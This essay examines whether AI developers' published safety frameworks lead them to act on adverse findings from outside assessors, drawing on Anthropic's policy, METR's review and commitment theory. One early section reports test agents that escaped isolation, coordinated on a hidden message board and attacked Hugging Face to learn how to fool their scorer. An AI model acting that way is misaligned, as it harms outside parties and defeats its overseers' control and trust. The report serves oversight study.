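# Do self-imposed safety commitments make AI developers comply with adverse audit findings?

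## What counts as a safety commitment, an independent audit and compliance?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have publicly promised to test those models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back if the right precautions are not ready. They also let outside organisations examine some of their models and working practices. Sometimes these outsiders find a problem, such as a safeguard that fails under attack or a flaw in one of the company's own tests. The company can then act on the finding or ignore it. To ask whether its earlier promises affect that choice, we first need to define "safety commitment", "independent audit" and "compliance", which people in the field use loosely.

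### Promises and their form

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Under one version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" risk and promised to release only those rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place (Carnegie Endowment, *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction*, 2024). A self-imposed commitment is any safety promise that a developer makes without being legally required to, even if a law later makes it enforceable. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, for instance, had promised by May 2025 to have an outsider check whether they were following their frameworks (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025). Frameworks consist largely of self-imposed commitments,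 but a developer can make one anywhere, including on social media.

The promise is usually conditional. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and will delay release or even further development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That ability is the "tripwire". Once a model has it, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone could run it and remove its refusals) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model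 nor keep it.

An if-then commitment takes effect only when the model reaches the tripwire, the capability named in the "if". To settle whether it has, testers would need to have novices with basic equipment try to build a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can responsibly do. They use easier tasks instead, often just questions about chemistry and biology. A low score is reassuring, because a model that does badly on those would make a poor weapons adviser. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the model may be near the tripwire or may only have memorised similar questions. Developers can leave a margin by triggering the safeguards when a model is near the tripwire. If they have left none, they can argue in good faith after an unfavourable test result that the promise does not apply yet. The if-then form also does not specify whether the developer or somebody else decides.

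Promises of this kind date from 2023. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that included testing by outside experts before release, and in September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, by its own account the first policy of its kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. The promises of 2026 concerned access. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first such evaluator, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. At the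 end of the month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The September pledges followed a break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and supposedly no route to the open internet. The agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) found a route through a piece of shared software, which they also used as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between July 8 and 13 roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about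 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it on July 19, and the company disclosed its own role on July 21. OpenAI later conceded, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that an internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about it. Axios covered this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

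### Kinds of outside examination

An independent audit is an examination by an outside organisation, the assessor, that checks a developer's safety claims or practices against evidence, including evidence the public cannot see. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack qualifies because its three authors work at outside nonprofits, two at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, and they worked from transcripts that OpenAI had not published. Some writers use the word more strictly. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when the standard is voluntary, and note that "audit" more often implies a legal duty and a higher level of assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for rigorous checks with deep access and grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Only at the highest could an auditor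 rule out serious deception by the company, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The broad definition used here is easy to meet, so it tells readers little about an audit unless they also know what the assessor examined.

A capability evaluation helps determine whether the condition in an if-then promise has been met. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside evaluations of GPT-5 included METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete on its own and a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and let some of them test it without its safeguards to see its underlying abilities.

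Safeguard testing concerns the "then" part of an if-then commitment. A "red team" tries to get dangerous help out of the protected model, and under the Carnegie Endowment paper's scheme, it certifies the safeguards only if its attempts fail. If an attempt succeeds, the team has made an adverse finding, which is an assessor's conclusion that a model, safeguard, method or practice is deficient, or that a release should not go ahead. A high capability score is not always an adverse finding, because the developer may have safeguards to match. A high score in virology, for example, becomes adverse when those safeguards are missing or when the developer had claimed that the model lacked that capability.

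In a methodology review, outside assessors examine how a developer tested its model but do not repeat the tests. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights. Because someone might retrain the published model for weapons work or hacking, OpenAI had tried to estimate the worst case by doing that retraining itself. Few outsiders have the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations.

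A compliance review is an outside check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework, and the way the developer applies it, is good enough to contain the risk. A developer with an undemanding framework can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. A developer that promises more has more ways to fail a compliance review.

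Incident investigations begin after something has gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR has since called for fuller investigations that also assess whether the developer's countermeasures address the root causes, though it concedes that these could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

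In embedded assessment, assessors work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff, and can carry out any of the examinations above. Under an agreement announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

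### Why METR refused the word "audit"

METR's early work shows how ignoring these distinctions can mislead people. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that later became METR tested it for dangerous abilities, and it did similar work with Anthropic on Claude. Some people concluded that METR had audited both models, but METR publicly clarified that it had not. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight". A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited. In the GPT-4 case, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the final version. A later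 comment, apparently from someone at METR, said METR issued the clarification because outsiders had come to believe that it officially oversaw all the labs and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

Anyone who classified GPT-4 as "audited" would have been falsely reassured by the lack of published findings. If the assessor may not publish, outsiders can't tell a model with no faults from one whose faults the company chose to ignore. A count of known adverse findings, and of how many the developers acted on, has the same problem.

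### Degrees of compliance

Compliance means acting on an adverse finding by fixing the fault, changing the method, or delaying or withholding the model. Acknowledging the finding is not enough. A developer that prints an assessor's criticism in its system card (the report that accompanies a new model) gives the public useful information but may not have changed anything.

Fixes are often partial. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI changed its retraining procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This mix of compliance and reasoned refusal is a respectable outcome, but a tally of "feedback received and addressed" would not show it. Brundage and colleagues cite simpler cases in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models and the developers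 dealt with them before release.

Delay usually sets a developer back more than a fix does, because its rivals keep going. Homewood and colleagues list three policies a developer could adopt in case a compliance review goes badly: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. Their "minimalist" package includes no delay, and even their "comprehensive" one requires delay only until the developer complies in key areas. A delay also doesn't ensure a fix, since a company can postpone a launch by a month and still release the product with the same fault.

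Compliance is verified when someone other than the developer has checked it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that it had quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and started building better-isolated test environments. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these measures and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their investigation therefore provides independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about whether the measures work.

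### The causal question

A developer that fixes a fault after making a promise might have fixed it anyway. The effect of the promise is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance that the developer acts on a finding after making the promise and *p*₀ is the chance that it would have acted on the same finding without one. The record of what developers did is direct evidence only of *p*₁. For a developer that made a promise and fixes nine faults in ten, the effect could be as large as 0.9, if it would otherwise have fixed none. The effect would be zero if the developer would have fixed nine in ten anyway, and −0.1 if it would have fixed all ten.

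Comparing developers that make safety commitments with developers that make none does not show how much the commitments affect compliance, since more cautious companies are presumably more likely to make them. Looking closely at a single case helps somewhat more. OpenAI's framework clearly shaped the gpt-oss review by supplying the question of whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to reach the framework's "High" level of capability. But a company about to publish weights it cannot recall has its own reasons for wanting that test to be sound, and OpenAI's account does not show that, without a framework, it would have rejected any of the recommendations.

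In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it, before the outside investigators published on August 26. The shutdown was therefore a response to the break-in itself, and counting it as compliance with an adverse finding would be a mistake. Later measures are harder to classify because the investigation partly informed OpenAI's own report.

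Homewood and colleagues judge that compliance reviews "likely" make developers keep to their frameworks more closely, a claim close to the causal question here. Their support comes from other fields, for example research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. This evidence bears on whether reviews help developers keep their promises, but not on whether having made a promise makes a developer more likely to act on a review's findings. One effect could be large even if the other is zero. A promise may also matter earlier, by leading the developer to agree to an assessment. The developer then has a finding it would not otherwise have had, but must still decide how to respond.

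A developer's motives are hard to determine even when its actions are public. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the November agreements as something no one was forcing OpenAI to do, but complained that they did not meet Altman's September pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the same agreements to political pressure, because OpenAI had linked them to the White House accord. Six companies made that accord voluntarily while the government was deciding whether to regulate them, so the two explanations partly overlap.

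## What do published safety frameworks require after an adverse finding?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to submit some of its risk assessments to outside reviewers, but not to follow their advice or even reply to it. The policy names the people who make each decision, so readers can trace an adverse finding from the assessor to those who can set it aside. This path is harder to trace in most developers' frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. They also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

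### When Anthropic must ask outsiders

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards it has in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. "Significantly redacted" means that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

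Any one of four parties can declare a report significantly redacted: the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body separate from management that elects some of Anthropic's directors). The Trust can also request a review, which may be public or private. It gained this power and the power to approve the choice of reviewers in April 2026 (Anthropic 2026, list of revisions). Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

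Either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

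The "normal" rate is how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can measure directly. Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. An assessor with the same data could estimate either rate differently and reach the opposite conclusion in good faith. A model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it does, so the assessor's conclusion would not make outside review compulsory. The assessor would have to persuade the company, or persuade the Trust to ask for a review.

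### One finding, step by step

METR published a disagreement of this kind on November 5, 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, presumably the one for automated research. This is a mild adverse finding, since METR disputed how to classify the models but accepted the overall level of risk.

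Under the policy, much of the decision-making comes before a finding like this. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report with the internal comments and any available external ones. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans to develop or release models. Afterwards they send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal comments. The policy does not list external comments among the things they must send.

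For a formal external review, Anthropic must give reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Even if both deadlines are met, an adverse finding could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report, and even longer after the chief executive approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this in future. METR's review, which was part of a wider investigation, appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. A finding that late can influence the next release, but not decisions the company has already carried out.

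The reviewers' report must cover the strength of Anthropic's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims, recommendations for reducing risk, and whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Under the policy, Anthropic then decides how to respond. Its next Risk Report must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, but the company can restate its old view there without mentioning the reviewers' view.

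The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore overrule an assessor on their own. They need the approval of the board and the Trust only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If they reject a finding for some other reason, such as a different reading of the data, the policy gives the assessor no appeal. The directors presumably keep their usual authority over management, but the policy gives them no vote on an ordinary Risk Report.

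In this case Anthropic did reply. A companion study that METR published the same day found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The policy's test is slightly different, because it compares current progress with a period before AI contributed much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

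Five days later Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this conclusion on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The report accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Anthropic therefore moved towards METR's position without conceding METR's point about the July models. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it is not known whether METR's finding affected the timing.

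The announcement also exposed an ambiguity in the rule on outside review. Read literally, the rule applies only when a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic had declared the threshold met based on models it had not yet built, so outside review would still be optional. But the policy lets expected acceleration count towards meeting the threshold and describes the threshold as its definition of "highly capable" models, which suggests that review is now required whenever a report is heavily redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee, decides how to interpret the policy and so would settle the question. Crossing the threshold would not by itself force Anthropic to pause, because the company removed its general pause pledge in February 2026.

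### Checking procedure and checking substance

About once a year Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, that the right two executives approved it and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version, as the policy requires. Anthropic could pass the review even if the report wrongly concluded that a model was below a threshold. A procedural review would not have produced METR's November finding, which was substantive.

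Procedural checks have some value. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. One set of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. But some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This can make a model look less capable than it is, so the lapse could have led to a wrong conclusion about risk. Anthropic judged the danger minimal and began tracking such gaps. It responded to the late tests by extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

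The policy gives Anthropic a firmer duty to act when an employee reports a possible breach and the report proves correct. The company must then take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The table compares this with the two kinds of outside review.

| | External review of a Risk Report | Annual procedural review | Employee's report of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts it? | A significantly redacted report on a "highly capable" model, or a request from the Trust | The calendar, about once a year | A concern raised by any member of staff, anonymously or by name |
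| What does it cover? | Evidence, reasoning, risks and redactions | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Possible breaches of the policy |
| Who receives the finding? | Anthropic and usually the public | Not specified | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another designated recipient; the board gets quarterly updates |
| Must Anthropic act on it? | No | No | Yes, if the report is substantiated |
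| Must Anthropic publish a response? | No | No | No, though it may announce a serious breach |

An employee who agreed with an outside reviewer could therefore sometimes oblige Anthropic to address the reviewer's criticism, but only if the criticism described a breach of the policy. An assessor who thinks Anthropic followed its rules but still misjudged a model can't use this route.

### How frameworks change

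To amend the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose the change and the board must approve it. The board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent, and assessors have no role. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny, including the new powers the Trust gained in April.

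The July revision is more relevant to METR's finding because it altered the threshold that METR later thought Anthropic's models might have crossed. That threshold is meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. Anthropic clarified that a large speed-up in research from AI tools would not count as crossing it if other obstacles had grown enough to keep overall progress steady or slowing. The argument is coherent, since progress may continue at its present pace if obstacles keep cancelling out the help from AI. But the clarification also made the threshold harder to reach, one week before the date of the models METR reviewed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the change with METR's review in mind, and outsiders can at least see it in the public changelog. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log, and reasons for each change, observers can't easily tell a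 sensible adjustment from a weaker promise.

OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which largely dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The pause looks like the if-then promise working as intended, although the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier had given OpenAI another strong reason for caution. The finding came from OpenAI's own evaluations, so the pause is weak evidence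 of what the company would do if an assessor reported the same thing and its own staff disagreed.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues published their comparison in December 2025. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and governs its own decisions. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so that readers can check the score.

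Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored zero on having an executive dedicated to managing risk, where Anthropic scored 75%.

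On external audit, the reported scores are 90% for G42, 75% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI, 25% for Cohere, and 10% each for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42 and Anthropic had both promised outside compliance reviews. A high score does not imply a promise to obey the auditor, since the policy for which Anthropic scored 75% left the decision to its own executives.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. Someone who preferred a different model of risk management might rank the companies differently, which would matter for small differences in the totals but much less for the finding that most frameworks are vague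 about who decides.

Some of the results are also out of date. Anthropic's Version 2.2 was in force when the study appeared, but the company replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. The new version keeps the annual procedural review. The external reviews of Risk Reports are newer, so the study could not have scored them. OpenAI's 50% applies to a framework that the company has since said it is rewriting.

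Roughly speaking, Anthropic promises to listen to outsiders under certain conditions, but not to do what they say. The industry as a whole probably promises less. Four of the eight companies with reported scores received only 10% for external audit, so they are unlikely to have made a firm promise even to hear from an auditor. The study concludes that frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

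A developer can do more than its framework requires. OpenAI answered its gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations, and Anthropic invited METR in before declaring that its threshold had been met. But if the framework did not require the developer to respond to an assessor, a good response does not count as keeping a commitment.

### Why developers keep the decision

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee defending the company's position conceded that a stronger policy would include serious third-party audits, but said no outside organisation could yet carry one out. In the meantime, the employee said, Anthropic would seek comments from outside experts and fund new evaluators. A critic replied that Anthropic could itself lift the limits that had hampered METR's early work. Another participant, apparently from METR, said METR could not promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading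 developer, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. This participant also suggested less demanding options, such as placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

Anthropic has since gone further than that last suggestion. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, though not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. The 2024 argument is now much weaker, because an outside organisation has examined a leading developer's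 internal evidence and publicly disagreed with it on a substantive point.

The argument still has some force. Although METR drew on extensive internal data for its November work, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. If both sides are unsure, giving the assessor the final word would not obviously make decisions more accurate. The better reason for doing so is that Anthropic loses money and falls behind rivals if it concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, and METR does not.

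Competition is also the main reason Anthropic now gives for limiting its promises. In its policy, the company argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. Still, it thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether every leading developer's case for safety is adequate. Its chief executive has since proposed legislation along these lines, with auditing and embedded evaluators among its five principles (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

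This is a serious argument against letting an assessor halt a release at only one company, but it does not justify letting a developer leave an adverse finding unanswered. Replying in writing within, say, 30 days would take some staff time and might embarrass Anthropic, but no rival would overtake it in the meantime. Regulators would also have something definite to check in places such as California, where a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

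## How could a promise raise the cost of ignoring a finding?

Under Anthropic's policy, two executives can overrule an assessor, and most other developers probably promise less than Anthropic does. But even a promise that doesn't oblige a developer to act on an adverse finding can give the developer more to lose by ignoring one. A large customer might leave, or a safety researcher might refuse to approve a release, because the company had said in writing that it would behave differently. Economists and political scientists worked out how such promises can change behaviour decades before AI developers began making them.

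### Binding oneself in advance

A person can sometimes gain by making one of his own options worse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth. Once the seller learns of the bet, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

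A developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready has also made one of its options worse, since releasing the model early now means breaking its word. But the developer can release itself from the promise, because its own executives and directors can amend the framework. Schelling pointed out that even the buyer's bet could be undone, but the seller would have to find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer. The developer may also care more about looking bound than about being bound. If it wants governments to hold off regulating, an impressive promise with an easy way out would suit it best.

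People rarely bet money on keeping a promise, so they stake their reputations instead. For example, a union that negotiates with many employers can tell one of them that conceding would weaken its position with the others. According to Schelling, this works only if the audience knows both the original position and the final outcome. A safety framework often meets only half of that condition, because anyone can read the promise but the public may never learn what an assessor found or what the developer did about it.

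Schelling's buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over someone else. The political theorist Jon Elster was more interested in people who bind themselves for their own protection, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster writes that people do this to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time-inconsistency (roughly, making a plan and abandoning it when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened). A developer has similar reasons to worry about how it will act later. Its founders may come to care more about revenue, or hand control to people who always cared more about it. It may sincerely plan to delay a dangerous release, then find the delay unbearable when a rival is about to launch.

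People can bind themselves by removing an option, by giving themselves more to lose if they take it, or by delaying when it becomes available. Verbeek (2007) attributes to Elster a stricter definition of commitment, under which people commit themselves only if they act now in order to have fewer options later. By that definition, a safety framework is not a commitment, because the developer can still release the model. The framework only gives the developer more to lose by releasing it, so its effect depends on how much more.

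Elster also came to doubt that political groups bind themselves. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, cites a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors only want to bind other people. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. Something similar may hold for companies. The people who draft a framework are probably among the most cautious in the company, and the rules mainly restrain product teams and later executives. This needn't weaken the promise and may even strengthen it, because the people who wrote the rules will want their colleagues to follow them.

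### Audience costs

The political scientist James Fearon built the idea of staking one's reputation into a formal model of international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Leaders in the model choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. An audience cost is the loss an actor suffers because observers see it break a public promise, beyond the loss from the act itself. A leader who backs down incurs this cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Once a crisis has begun, publicly known military strength does not directly affect which side backs down in the model. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences.

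The words "over and above" matter because only the loss added by breaking a promise is an effect of the promise. A president who abandons an ally loses support from voters who wanted to defend it, and he may lose more if he had publicly promised to defend it. Similarly, a developer that releases a model with a known fault may lose some customers because of the fault and others because it broke a promise.

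The theory may not transfer well to AI developers. Political scientists still dispute how much audience costs matter in actual crises. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, describes a 2007 study by Tomz, which found that audience costs rise when a country backs down after fighting has begun but found no evidence that presidents can control their size before then. If companies are similar, a developer can't make itself more trustworthy by promising in stronger terms. The public may also care much more about whether a model is safe than about whether the company was consistent. Disputes over how a company tested a model also usually get less news coverage than threats of war.

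### What an outside review adds

Homewood and colleagues begin their case for compliance reviews by pointing out that the staff who carry out a framework know whether the company is following it, but directors, employees in other departments and people outside the company rarely do. A reviewer spots lapses the staff have overlooked, and people sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviews also make staff feel more accountable to their colleagues, their managers and the auditors. Outsiders have more reason to believe an independent reviewer than a company that vouches for itself.

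This makes it plausible that reviews uncover lapses and discourage some of them. It gives less reason to think the company will correct what the reviewer finds, because someone still has to give it an incentive to do so. Homewood and colleagues partly concede this. They think a company that only announces that a review took place may lack an incentive to fix the problems, and that publishing a summary of the findings could increase its motivation.

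A promise could supply some of the missing incentive by turning a technical criticism into evidence that the company broke its word. The promise also depends on the review, because observers can't punish a breach they don't know about. The pressure reaches decision-makers differently depending on whether it comes from outside or inside the company.

### The reputational route

Customers, investors, journalists and governments can all punish a developer for ignoring a finding, if they hear of it. Business customers have an obvious interest because many of them send sensitive data through a model, or build products on it, while knowing little about what happens inside the company that made it. Governments have more power because they can impose binding rules, and a developer that breaks its voluntary promises weakens its case against such rules.

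Investors can react very quickly to a developer's visible mistakes. Schuett (2023) recalls in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 9% of its share price, or about $100 billion in market value, after the chatbot Bard made some mistakes in a public demonstration. Because investors were reacting to the mistakes and not to a broken safety promise, the episode is good evidence that visible faults are expensive, but it doesn't show how much a promise would add to the cost.

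How a developer responds to a finding may also influence its rivals. According to Homewood and colleagues, some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If such a company learns that a rival has ignored a finding, it may see this as a reason to relax its own standards. Evidence that the rival is keeping its promises could have the opposite effect. Homewood and colleagues hope that published reviews would reduce the pressure to rush out untested models.

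AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, argues that a company that announces a good action can get credit for it and becomes more likely to carry it out. The credit may be part of the reason, because a company with a reputation for caution has more to lose. But a company can also get the credit with little risk. Technology companies already advertise security certificates while keeping the audit reports confidential. Nuclear plants may announce that experts from their industry association have reviewed them, though the results stay secret. An AI developer could likewise advertise its outside assessors and still be fairly sure that nobody would hear about a finding it ignored, unless the assessors had a strong right to publish.

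### The institutional route

Pressure from inside the company does not depend on publicity. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza's observation that the crew were obeying Ulysses when they refused to untie him. Similarly, a safety researcher who cites the framework to block a release is following the company's standing order over a manager's latest one. Without a written rule, she could only offer her opinion of the risk, and the manager could reasonably disagree.

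Ulysses had also put wax in the rowers' ears, so the song didn't tempt them, but employees who own shares in a developer may want a launch as much as its executives do. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards, and they suggest that a release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing.

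Employees who object to ignoring a finding can resign. The company then has to replace them, and they can cite a written promise as a reason for leaving that outsiders can check. However, resigning is a large personal sacrifice, and the company loses the people most likely to object next time.

Directors can do more than employees, since they can usually replace the chief executive. But they often hear only what the executives choose to tell them, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require executives to pass on outside comments. Schuett proposes an internal audit team, which would report directly to the board on whether the company manages its risks properly. Such teams are standard in banking and at most listed companies. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. If an assessor found a flaw in a developer's tests,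 internal auditors could make sure the directors heard about it.

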